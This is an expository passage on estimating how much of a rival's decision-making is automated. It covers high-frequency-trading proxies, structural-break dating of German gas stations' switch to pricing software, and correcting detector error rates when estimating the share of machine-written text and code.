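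Message 3 meets all three conditions after a gap of two milliseconds. Its reference number links it to message 4, and message 5, another order to sell 100 shares, follows 11 milliseconds later. The gap between messages 6 and 7 is three milliseconds, and the gap between 8 and 9 is 11. The run ends when an order trades in full or no matching order appears in time. Each message can belong to only one run.

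The time limit applies only to the gap between a cancellation and its replacement. Hasbrouck and Saar explain in *Strategic Runs FAQ* that an order may stand for any length of time without breaking the run. If nothing in the market changes, even a very fast algorithm has no reason to move its order, and it would lose its place in the queue by doing so. In the ADC run, for example, the order posted in message 21 stood for 803 milliseconds, and its replacement arrived in the same millisecond as its cancellation. The whole run had 142 messages and lasted 77 seconds.

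The rule can mistakenly link orders from different traders, especially since 100 shares is a common order size. In an earlier stretch of ADC's messages, two algorithms seem to be outbidding each other, one for 100 shares and one for 300. An observer can tell them apart only because their order sizes differ.

Hasbrouck and Saar therefore counted only runs of at least ten messages. A ten-message run like this one needs four inferred links. If each had a 20 percent chance of being accidental, independently of the others, all four would be accidental only 0.16 percent of the time. The gaps also suggest that most links are not accidental. If accidental links were spread evenly over the 100 milliseconds, about 60 percent of them would come after the first 40. Fewer than 10 percent of all the actual links did, so at most about a sixth would be accidental. The true share could be higher, because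 competing algorithms also react within milliseconds of a cancellation.

Finally, they weighted each run by how long it lasted. The ADC run was active for 77 seconds of a ten-minute interval, so it added 0.129 to that interval's score. If the run actually came from two algorithms, one after the other, the score would barely change.

One check compared the score with a Nasdaq dataset that identified trades by 26 high-frequency firms. The rank correlation was about 0.81 and the ordinary correlation about 0.65. But Nasdaq's list left out the trading desks of large banks, so the comparison shows agreement between two imperfect measures, not the accuracy of either.

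### The Indian test

*Identifying High Frequency Trading activity without proprietary data* (Chakrabarty, Comerton-Forde and Pascual, 2022) provides a better test, using every message for 50 large stocks on India's National Stock Exchange from May to July 2015. Two flags on each order showed whether it came through the exchange's system for algorithmic orders and whether the firm was trading for itself or for a client.

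Chakrabarty and colleagues classed algorithmic orders for a firm's own account as high-frequency trading. They attributed algorithmic orders for clients to agency algorithms, which typically split an investor's large purchase into many small ones. They classed all other orders as non-algorithmic.

They then computed each proxy twice, once using only high-frequency traders' messages (the "true" version) and once using everyone's messages, as an outsider would have to (the proxy version). *Identifying HFT Activity without Proprietary Data* (2021), by the same researchers, had tested the eight proxies above. The later paper adds a ninth, the number of immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange must either fill at once or discard.

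Chakrabarty and colleagues had to adapt the strategic run measure before using it, because the exchange charges automated traders by the number of messages they send. Revising an order takes one message, while cancelling it and placing a new one takes two, so traders revised orders about 17 times as often as they cancelled them. A rule that looked only for cancellations would have missed most of the activity. The adapted measure let revisions extend a run if they came less than 500 milliseconds apart on average and did not increase the order's size. An observer applying a proxy in a new setting needs to check which behavior the local rules encourage.

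The table gives their results for 30-second windows. The first column of figures is calculated from the paper's average counts per minute, which for most proxies cover orders near the best prices. The last column is explained below.

| Proxy | High-frequency traders' share of the count | Correlation with the true version | Share of distinctive high-frequency activity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
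| Strategic runs | 95% | 0.98 | 79% |
| Monitoring intensity | 81% | 0.97 | 48% |
| Speed of response | 75% | 0.94 | 29% |
| Message traffic | 72% | 0.97 | 34% |
| Fleeting orders | 71% | 0.92 | 35% |
| Immediate-or-cancel orders | 57% | 0.82 | 35% |
| Quote intensity | 52% | 0.89 | 44% |
| Cancellations | 46% | 0.78 | 29% |
| Flickering quotes | not a count | 0.68 | 5% |

The paper reports both rank and ordinary correlations, but its text and table give the two sets opposite labels. The other set is similar, ranging from 0.74 to 0.99 in the same windows.

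Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that all nine proxies capture high-frequency trading well. The correlations are less impressive than they look, because each proxy includes the activity it is supposed to stand for. Suppose high-frequency activity has a standard deviation of $\sigma_H$, everyone else's has $\sigma_R$, and the two vary independently. The correlation between high-frequency activity and the total is then

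$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_R^2}}$$

If $\sigma_H$ is three times $\sigma_R$, the correlation is 0.95, even though the other traders' messages add only noise. It falls to 0.32 if $\sigma_H$ is a third of $\sigma_R$. The table broadly fits this explanation, since the proxies that high-frequency traders dominate tend to have the highest correlations. In a market with few such traders, message traffic could be a poor proxy for their activity.

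Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether each proxy tracks high-frequency traders in particular or just overall trading activity. For each proxy, they predicted the high-frequency traders' activity from that of the other two groups and kept the part left unexplained. They then measured how much of that remainder the proxy could explain.

Strategic runs did far better than the other measures, explaining 79 percent of the distinctive activity of high-frequency traders but only about 1 percent of that of agency algorithms and almost none of that of non-algorithmic traders. Cancellations were the worst at telling the groups apart, explaining 29 percent for high-frequency traders and 33 percent for agency algorithms. This is because both kinds of algorithm cancel orders, but an agency algorithm working through a client's purchase seldom needs to reprice the same order ten times in quick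 succession. Agency algorithms produced about one strategic run every two minutes in each stock, while high-frequency traders produced more than ten a minute.

The Indian data cover only three months. In *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues argue that conventional proxies do a poor job of tracking changes in high-frequency trading over time. They used supervised learning to train models that take public data and predict the high-frequency activity recorded at the same moments in a proprietary dataset. They then used the models to estimate high-frequency activity for all US stocks from 2010 to 2023, and report that these estimates outperform the usual proxies.

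Both findings can be right, because a proxy may distinguish busy half-minutes from quiet ones and still drift over the years as technology and fees change. This drift matters when judging whether a rival is becoming more automated. Supervised learning doesn't remove the problem entirely, because anyone using a model trained on one set of labels has to assume that the patterns it learned still hold later.

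### Classifying accounts instead of markets

A regulator that can see which account sent each order can classify traders one by one. Andrei Kirilenko, chief economist of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and his colleagues did this for a futures market during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They looked for accounts that traded heavily but held little inventory during the day and at its end. According to WatersTechnology's *Can High Frequency Trading Be Defined?*, only 16 of 15,000 accounts fit this description.

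An account that buys 10,000 contracts, sells 9,990 and never holds more than 50 at a time would fit the description, but a pension fund that buys 10,000 and keeps them would not. Neither criterion measures speed or computer use, so the method relies on the assumption that nobody could trade so much while holding so little without a fast machine. That is plausible for 16 accounts out of 15,000 but would be less plausible with a looser cutoff. The method can also miss fast traders who hold positions for longer or offset them in another market.

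Researchers have also applied cluster analysis to the servers through which orders reach the Tokyo Stock Exchange. This technique groups servers that are similar on several measurements, such as cancellation rate, without requiring a threshold set in advance. But the groups are unlabeled, so someone still has to decide which one contains the high-frequency traders.

The choice of definition can nearly double the estimated amount of high-frequency trading. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, written for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) applied two methods to the same 100 stocks, using May 2013 data from nine countries. One method relied on a list of firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The other used order lifetimes, classifying a firm's trading in a stock as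 high-frequency if the firm could change or cancel its orders quickly enough.

| Method | Share of value | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of firms | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Order lifetime, total | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| Order lifetime, listed firms only | 19% | 25% | 55% |
| Order lifetime, investment banks only | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Order lifetime, other firms only | 2% | 2% | 1% |

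Investment banks account for most of the difference. They were not on the list, because high-frequency trading is only part of their business, but many had desks fast enough to meet the lifetime rule. When a bank met the rule, all of its trading in the stock counted as high-frequency, including slower orders for clients.

Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014) records that ESMA presented 24 percent as a lower bound and 43 percent as an upper bound. Neither bound is strict. Listed firms accounted for 24 percent of value traded, but only 19 points of that also met the lifetime rule, and at least one of the two methods flags 48 percent of all value traded. A separate ESMA risk report, covered by Finextra, gave about 22 percent of value and 60 percent of orders, also for 100 stocks in nine countries.

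No threshold for order lifetime would separate the groups cleanly. Among listed firms, 40 percent of orders lasted less than 0.2 seconds, while 40 percent of investment banks' orders lasted less than five seconds. Yet the quickest quarter of investment banks changed their orders faster than the median listed firm. A fixed threshold will also classify more trading as high-frequency each time computers get faster, while a threshold set relative to the market's median could miss a speed-up that affects everyone equally.

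### Fast trading and automated trading

EU law distinguishes automation from speed. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides details such as whether and when to place an order, and at what price and quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Software that only passes orders on to an exchange does not count as algorithmic trading. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that also uses infrastructure built to reduce delays, sends large numbers of messages, and leaves individual orders to the system.

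The proxies mostly detect high-frequency traders, who are only a subset of automated traders. An algorithm that buys 500 shares for a pension fund every ten minutes is fully automatic in its timing, but it produces no strategic runs and few fleeting orders. In the Indian data, agency algorithms sent about 24 percent of the algorithmic messages near the best prices but produced less than 5 percent of the strategic runs. Because agency algorithms produce so few of them, strategic runs are the best proxy for high-frequency trading but a poor measure of automation as a whole.

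Two other proxies, immediate-or-cancel orders and responses within 100 milliseconds, are better signs of automation in general. Algorithms of either kind produced about 99 percent of each in the Indian data, so an observer who sees either can be fairly confident that a machine was involved. Their absence is only weak evidence against automation, since a slow algorithm may never produce either.

The timing of messages sometimes reveals slow algorithms. Hasbrouck and Saar sorted Nasdaq messages by the millisecond within the second at which they arrived, and found peaks 10 to 30 milliseconds after each full second and again at around 150. They attributed these peaks to agency algorithms that check the market once a second and respond after a short delay for processing and transmission. But the pattern was for the market as a whole, across hundreds of millions of messages. An algorithm that trades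 a few times an hour at irregular moments would leave much the same record as a person trading manually.

Even a perfect count of automated orders would not show how much people had decided. With an agency algorithm, a portfolio manager chooses the stock and the amount, and the algorithm only divides and times the purchase, so a hundred automated orders may carry out one human decision.

The measured share of high-frequency traders also depends on the unit counted. In the Indian data, they sent 83 percent of all messages but initiated only 23 percent of trades. If two rivals agreed to cap the automated share at 50 percent, this market would exceed the cap when measured by messages but might meet it when measured by trades, depending on how many trades the agency algorithms initiated.

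### Where the labels came from

The Indian test was possible because the exchange recorded how each order entered its system on arrival, so researchers didn't have to infer the labels from speed or cancellations. Inferring them that way would have made the test circular. The exchange also handled nearly 80 percent of Indian share trading during the period, so its records covered most of the market.

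The labels record whether an order was algorithmic and on the firm's own account, but not whether it was fast, so a slow algorithm trading a firm's own money counts as high-frequency. Traders in the non-algorithmic group also placed an average of 6.5 fleeting orders a minute in each stock, which is hard to explain because a person could hardly enter an order and change it within a tenth of a second. The paper does not discuss this anomaly, but either some software-driven orders carried the non-algorithmic label or the count includes changes that traders did not make by hand.

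The data also did not identify individual accounts, so the test measures how well a proxy tracks the amount of high-frequency trading in a stock, but not how often it would misclassify a particular firm. By contrast, an observer watching a single rival usually knows whose actions they are seeing. The observer can therefore measure response speeds or link successive actions without guessing at identities, but has no record of which actions a machine decided.

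Few other fields have comparable labels. Moltbook and network security lack them, and online shops do not usually mark which prices software has set. An army or AI laboratory may log which of its decisions were automatic, but a rival could test a method against those logs only if their owner released them.

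## Dating a competitor's switch to automated pricing

An observer with no record of which decisions a machine made can still compare a rival with its own past. If a shop changed its prices five times a day for a year and now changes them eight times a day, it has changed something about how it sets prices. The shop's earlier record is the benchmark, so the observer does not need a universal profile of how machines behave. The comparison also removes the effect of anything constant about the shop, such as a fixed delay before its prices become public. The observer is looking for a structural break, a date at which the statistical behavior of a series changes.

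*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to identify which German gas stations had adopted pricing software, and when, in order to study whether the software raises fuel prices. Trade publications reported that it became widely available in Germany in 2017, but gas stations and software suppliers were secretive about who used it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from prices.

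### The stations and their markers

German stations must report every price change to a government office within a minute, and websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Assad and colleagues used records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, they computed three weekly markers that software might change: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a competitor.

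Assad and colleagues measured response time against the nearest station of another brand within one kilometer, counting the minutes from that station's price change to the next change at the station under study. A station that changes its prices often will have a short response time even if it ignores its competitors, because its next change always comes soon. They therefore controlled for the number of price changes when they tested response time.

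Among stations with a break in the number of price changes, the average rose from 6.2 to 9.1 a day. Among those with a break in response time, the average fell from 63 minutes to 54. A person could easily match either of the later figures, so a test based on the limits of human speed would have found nothing in these averages. The change is visible only when each station is compared with its own past.

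The size of price changes is a less natural marker, since software might make them larger or smaller depending on how customers react. The average change rose only from 2.7 to 2.9 cents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a later work by two of the researchers, lists four markers for the version accepted for publication. The list keeps the number of changes and the speed of response, but replaces size with how strongly a station reacts to shocks in crude oil prices and in local weather. The new markers better match the software that suppliers advertise, which takes costs, traffic and weather into account.

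### From one date to many

Testing for a break is simplest when the observer already suspects a particular date. Suppose a station averages 5 price changes a day in the 30 days before that date and 8 a day in the 30 days after, with a standard deviation of 2 in both periods. The test statistic compares the squared difference between the averages with the difference that random variation would produce:

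$$F = \frac{(8-5)^2}{2^2\left(\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}\right)} = \frac{9}{0.267} \approx 34$$

If nothing had changed, $F$ would exceed about 4 only 5 percent of the time, so 34 is strong evidence of a break.

The calculation assumes that each day is an independent observation, but a station's pricing today usually resembles its pricing yesterday. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, thirty days carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and $F$ falls to about 11.

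The observer usually doesn't know the date of the switch. Assad and colleagues used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which computes $F$ for every candidate week and keeps the largest value. They call the week with that value the best-candidate break. They excluded the first and last 15 percent of the period, where one side of the comparison would have too little data, leaving about 110 candidate weeks. The test therefore cannot correctly date a switch in the last five months of the record, which is a drawback for anyone monitoring a rival in real time.

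Searching requires a higher threshold because each additional date tested could produce a large $F$ by chance. If the 110 tests were independent, the threshold would need to rise from about 4 to about 12 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. But tests on neighboring weeks use almost the same data, so they are far from independent, and the correct threshold is 8.68. The toy station's $F$ exceeds this threshold easily if its days are independent and narrowly if they are correlated.

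Of the 13,022 real stations that Assad and colleagues could test, 12,919 also had a significant break in the number of price changes. Stations change their pricing for many reasons over three years, and the test will also fit a sudden step to a gradual drift. A significant break in one marker is therefore almost no evidence of automation.

### Two breaks within four weeks

Assad and colleagues classed a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had their best-candidate breaks within four weeks of each other. This rule picked out 3,323 stations, or 21 percent of the total. The paper's introduction gives about 30 percent, the same figure as in an earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) that allowed eight weeks between breaks. Clark and Ershov report about 20 percent with the revised markers, but these may not be the same stations.

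The timing of the breaks is the main evidence that they reflect software adoption. More than half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017, just as the software was reportedly becoming available. If the breaks had been spread evenly over the 110 weeks, about a quarter would have fallen in those months.

Some stations would qualify by luck. Two unrelated dates, each equally likely to fall in any of 110 weeks, will land within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. At most 11,603 stations had significant breaks in both the number and the size of their price changes, so by this rough calculation, coincidence alone could produce around 900 matches. Assad and colleagues found 2,465, far more than luck would explain, but perhaps a third of those could still be accidental. This pair of markers matters most because it accounts for about three-quarters of all the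 adopters.

The markers also differ in how well they fit the 2017 explanation. Just over 20 percent of the breaks in the size of price changes fell in the spring and summer of 2017, about what an even spread would give. Breaks in the number of price changes clustered strongly, with nearly half in the same months. But those breaks occurred at some 6,000 stations, and the rule classified only 3,323 stations as adopters over all three years. Either the rule missed many adopters, or something else in 2017 led stations without the software to change their prices more often.

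### Other causes of the same break

A station without software could be mistaken for an adopter if it was reacting to a neighbor that had it. A manager trying to keep up with a competitor that starts changing its prices nine times a day will also make more changes and respond sooner. Assad and colleagues checked for this in postal codes with exactly two stations. About 490 of these markets had at least one adopter, and in 390 of them the other station never qualified as one. Reacting to an adopter therefore doesn't usually make a station look like one, though it may explain some of the cases in which both stations qualified.

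A change in commercial policy can also cause a break. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty card holders that its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest competitors. Shell and Aral, the two largest brands, then began raising their prices around midday, and smaller brands followed. Assad and colleagues suspect that the lasting effects of this policy caused many of the 2016 breaks in price size, since Shell and Aral stations account for more than 40 percent of them. Requiring breaks in two markers does not fully solve the problem, because the same two brands also accounted for about two-thirds of the stations whose price size and response time broke together in mid-2016.

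A new manager could have the same effect at a single station. If the previous manager checked competitors' prices twice a day and the new one checks every hour, the number of price changes and the response time will both change in the same week. The test would date the new manager's arrival correctly, but the observer would mistake it for a switch to automated pricing.

Comparing the rival with similar firms helps rule out causes that affect everyone. If the toy station went from 5 changes a day to 8 while comparable stations went from 5 to 7, only one of its three extra changes is specific to it. But when a whole industry automates at once, subtracting the common change also removes the effect the observer wants to measure.

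### Switches that leave no break

A rival that automated its pricing before the record began may show no break at all. Assad and colleagues acknowledge that they would label a station that adopted before 2016 as a non-adopter. Some stations may have done so, since one supplier, Kalibrate, had contracts with German fuel brands by then. Looking for changes over time shows when a rival became more automated, but a series without a break is equally consistent with manual pricing throughout and automated pricing throughout.

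Gradual adoption is harder to detect than a sudden switch. If the toy station's price changes rise steadily from 5 a day to 8 over the 60 days instead of jumping halfway through, the average is 5.75 in the first half and 7.25 in the second. $F$ at the midpoint then falls from 34 to about 8, just below the threshold of 8.68. A longer record would make the change detectable, but the test would still give a single date for something that took two months. A rival that automates one department at a time over several years would be even harder to date.

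Assad and colleagues checked whether their dates were well defined by comparing the two weeks with the highest $F$ values at each station. Those weeks were adjacent at three-quarters of stations. This supports the exact position of the main peak, but it doesn't rule out another break at a different time. Neighboring weeks share so much data that the second-highest value will usually be next to the highest, even when the series has another, smaller peak a year later.

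### Amazon sellers and online retailers

Other methods use current behavior, so they can detect a seller that has been automated from the start. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) looked for algorithmic sellers on Amazon by measuring how closely each seller's price followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. If the lowest competing price moves from $20 to $18 to $22, and a seller's price moves from $19.99 to $17.99 to $21.99, the seller is evidently following a rule.

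A person can follow the same rule by hand, so the correlation between sellers' prices is convincing evidence of automation only when the price changes are too frequent or too numerous for a person to make. Changes in costs common to all sellers can make their prices move together. The method also misses algorithms that set prices from demand forecasts without tracking competitors' prices.

How often an online retailer can change its prices is also evidence about its technology. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay found that some retailers have technology for more frequent price changes and automated responses to competitors. Of the five large retailers they compared, two could update prices once a week, one once a day and two within each hour. If a retailer's prices change only at one fixed time each week, an observer can infer that its system releases them in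 batches, but the timing doesn't show whether a person or software chose them. Hourly changes that follow competitors' prices across a large catalog are much harder to explain without automated decisions.

Adams et al. (2026) list studies of this kind in online retailing, rental housing, gasoline and pharmaceuticals, most of which examine how pricing algorithms affect competition. A few mislabeled firms are tolerable for that purpose, because errors unrelated to the outcome mostly make the estimated effect smaller. Such errors are less tolerable when an observer wants to accuse a particular rival of breaking a promise.

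### Checking the labels

Gas stations have no equivalent of the order flags that let researchers test market proxies in India. Even the date their pricing software arrived is disputed. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available to German stations since the summer. The company later told Assad and colleagues that its software had never been active in Germany. Other suppliers were active there, so adoption may still have been widespread in 2017, but that account depends on publicity that one of the companies has contradicted.

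Profit margins offer an indirect check on the labels, which were not based on them. A simple before-and-after regression found almost no change in adopters' margins. That comparison can mislead because stations may adopt software in response to local conditions that also affect their profits. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Using this method, they estimated that margins rose by about 9 percent, or about 15 percent in the later version that Clark and Ershov describe.

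Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and that in markets with two or three stations they rose only if all of them were labeled as adopters. Random labels would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the breaks probably reflect a real change in how brands set prices. It is less certain that the change was automation, because a headquarters that told its managers to match every price cut immediately might get similar results without software.

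Even a correct adoption date does not show how much of the pricing people still decide. Station owners can set a minimum price or change the algorithm's goals, and Assad and colleagues could not tell whether owners had fully handed over their pricing. One supplier said that 80 to 90 percent of owners leave the default operation alone, which would mean that 10 to 20 percent intervene.

People may also take control back after delegating it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices in a repeated market game. Many adopted it, but participants repeatedly overrode its decisions or undercut its prices, which discouraged further adoption. A firm that behaved this way would switch back and forth between human and automated pricing, and a test for a single break would give only one date for all of those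 switches.

Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of the pricing software that gas stations use, mainly to learn whether competing stations rely on the same algorithm. If the census also recorded adoption dates, researchers could count how many of the stations labeled as adopters had the software and how many adopters the method missed, then correct the estimated share of adopters.

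## Estimating the share of decisions made by machine

An observer checking whether a rival has stayed under a cap on its share of automated decisions has to estimate that share, because knowing when the rival switched to automation doesn't show how much it automated. A test that labels individual decisions as human or machine can provide the estimate even if many of the labels are wrong, as long as the observer knows how often the test is wrong.

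### From flags to a share

Suppose a test examines a rival's decisions one at a time and flags those that look machine-made. Applied to single decisions, the detection rate $D$ is the share of machine decisions that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of human decisions that it flags. If machines make a share $s$ of all decisions, the share flagged is

$$f = sD + (1-s)F$$

The first term covers machine decisions that the test catches, and the second covers human decisions that it flags by mistake. Solving for $s$ gives

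$$s = \frac{f - F}{D - F}$$

If the test flags 23 percent of decisions, with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the estimated share is 0.18/0.75, or 24 percent. For 1,000 decisions, the numbers break down like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by machines | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| Made by people | 38 | 722 | 760 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

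The observer sees only the totals, 230 flagged and 770 unflagged, and cannot tell which 38 of the flagged decisions people made or which 48 of the unflagged decisions machines made. The estimate doesn't need that information because it depends only on the number of errors of each kind, which stays close to its average over many decisions. With 1,000 independent decisions, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 3.5 percentage points either way.

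A test can help estimate a share even if it is nearly useless for judging a single case. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits (recorded sets of changes to a program) from 1,226 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed the signatures that AI coding agents leave on their work, then trained detectors to recognize the agents' commits. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's 86 percent of the time. But only 5.9 percent of the commits came from identified agents, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced more false flags than true ones. At most 33 percent of the flagged commits were known to be an agent's. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, but accusing a developer on the basis of one flag would probably be a mistake.

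### When the detection rate drifts

Now suppose the rival replaces its software with a newer system whose decisions look more like people's, and the true detection rate falls to 35 percent. Machines still make 24 percent of the decisions, but the test flags fewer of them:

$$f = 0.24\times 0.35 + 0.76\times 0.05 = 0.122$$

An observer who still assumes a detection rate of 80 percent will calculate

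$$\frac{0.122-0.05}{0.80-0.05} \approx 0.10$$

The estimate has fallen from 24 percent to about 10 percent, although the rival's automated share has not changed. Collecting more decisions would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The estimate can even move in the opposite direction from the true share. If the rival doubled its automated share to 48 percent while the detection rate fell to 35 percent, the estimate would drop from 24 to 19 percent, and the rival would seem to be returning decisions to people.

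Drift of this size is realistic. Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on earlier months and tested them on later ones. For GitHub's Copilot agent, the chance that the detector ranked an agent commit above a human one fell from 83 to 61 percent within ten months, then later recovered. It fell because fewer of the agent's commits carried a standard message template that the detector had learned to recognize. Detectors also did worse on agents missing from their training data. One that relied on word frequencies scored 52 percent on Anthropic's Claude Code, where guessing would score 50. A rival's private software will usually be missing from the training data too.

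There is a more cautious calculation that survives drift. No detection rate can exceed 100 percent, so setting $D$ to 1 gives a lower bound:

$$s \ge \frac{f-F}{1-F}$$

In the original example, the automated share must be at least 0.18/0.95, or 19 percent, whatever the test's detection rate. After the drift, the bound falls to 7.6 percent, which is weaker but still valid. Calculating the bound requires only the false-alarm rate, which an observer may be able to measure on decisions the rival made before it had suitable software. The remaining risk is that the rival's people have changed their habits since then.

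### Machine-written text

Text is where researchers have applied this approach most widely. Liang and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. Because programs that classify single documents were unreliable, they estimated the share for the whole collection directly. They gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive and had it write reviews of its own. From these and from older human reviews, they estimated how often each word appears in machine text and in human text. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best explained the reviews they wanted to measure. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a passage $x$ under human writing and $Q(x)$ its probability under machine writing, the best estimate is the $\alpha$ that maximizes

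$$\prod_i \big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

With a single word, the method reduces to the formula above. If a word appears in 2 percent of human sentences, 10 percent of machine sentences and 3 percent of the sentences under study, the estimated share written by machine is (3 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 12.5 percent. Using many words makes the estimate steadier. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which applies such techniques to government documents, gives Liang and colleagues' result as 6.5 to 16.9 percent of review text just after ChatGPT's release.

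$Q$ is the weak point because researchers have to guess which models and prompts the writers used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that applied this kind of method to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated machine shares of 35 percent and 18 percent.

Holzwarth and colleagues avoided the guess by using the lower bound. They tracked 379 words that became more common after language models spread, such as "delves" and "potential". The word "these", for example, appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 percent. Even if every machine-edited abstract contained the word, the machine-edited share would have to be at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. They then counted papers containing at least one word from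 a larger set. Nearly every machine-edited paper contains one, so the bound rises close to the true share. In simulations with known shares, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

By this method, 89 percent of full biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs of machine writing or editing somewhere in the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections. Likewise, an observer who treats a rival's whole contract as one decision will find more machine involvement than one who counts each clause separately.

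Earlier estimates were far lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the figure for all papers published in 2024 at around 10 percent, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52 percent for full biomedical papers that year. Much of the difference comes from method, because counting the excess use of a few words misses every machine-edited text that doesn't contain them. Surveys are closer to the higher figures. In one from mid-2025, more than 70 percent of researchers said they used language models for help with writing. But the new method assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend. If people have picked up words from the machine text they read, some of the 89 percent is human writing.

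Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* how far error rates can shift outside the laboratory. They set their main detector to flag 1 percent of human-written test texts. On web pages from before 2022, when there was almost no machine text to find, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The detector seems to have been reacting to site templates. Its detection rate for English was 89.9 percent on benchmarks that included texts from the same collection as its training data, but 72.5 percent without those texts.

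With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 72.5 percent, the formula would put the machine share of those old mixed-language pages at 38 percent, although the true share was close to zero. Visokay and colleagues instead estimated separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page and accounted for the uncertainty in their result. They estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 29.5 percent for .com sites and 5.8 percent for .gov sites.

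This accuracy for the web as a whole does not apply to a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and an average error rate is not enough to determine whether the detector was right about this story.

### Machine-written code

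Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, applied the share formula to Python code. They started with about 4,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, most of them before AI tools could help. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description, which produced pairs of human and machine code that did the same job. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, measured its error rates on pairs it had not seen, and used those rates to correct the share of GitHub functions it flagged as machine-written.

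Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1 percent of the Python functions contributed by US developers in December 2024. The estimate was 24.3 percent for Germany, 21.6 percent for India and 11.7 percent for China. The later version of their paper, published in *Science* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and gives 29 percent for the United States.

The correction assumes that the classifier performs as well on real code as on its test pairs. All the machine code in those pairs came from three OpenAI models, each writing a complete function in one attempt. The classifier may detect machine code less often when developers used other models or edited the output. If these practices are more common in China than in the United States, part of the gap between the two countries could be a difference in detection.

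Other researchers count the signatures that coding agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Signatures produce very few false alarms, but their detection rate is unknown because users can switch them off. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several kinds of signature across 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025, which is a lower bound. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many adoption studies do, would have found 3.3 percent of those commits.

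Other estimates count projects instead of commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. A study of more than 120,000 repositories, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), put the share at 22 to 29 percent by February 2026. A project can count even if agents made only a handful of its thousands of commits, so these figures measure how widely agents are used but not how much of the work they do.

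### Who wrote it and who decided it

All of these studies measure who produced an output, which may not be who made the decision. Suppose a bank's loan officers decide every application themselves but use a language model to write the letters. A perfect text detector would report a machine share of 100 percent, although people made every decision. If a model decided the applications and clerks wrote the letters, the detector would report zero.

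Software companies often work in the first way. By October 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, and engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The finished code contains little evidence of whether the engineers scrutinized it or simply approved it.

People hired for their own judgment may also hand the work to a machine without telling anyone. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, used language models for a paid summarization job. A rival could employ enough reviewers to pass any workload test while a model does much of the reviewing, perhaps without its managers knowing.

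An observer who wants to know about decisions should therefore study the rival's choices, such as the amount of a loan, the target of a strike or the size of a trade, rather than the wording of the result. Wording is still useful when it contains the reasons for a choice, but a machine can write the reasons for a person's decision, and a person can write them for a machine's.

### Chess

Chess is the closest long-running case of a promise to keep decisions human. The rules require players to choose their own moves, and each move is both the decision and the observable output. Because engines (chess programs) have long been stronger than any person, officials have had to work out from the moves alone whether a player had help.

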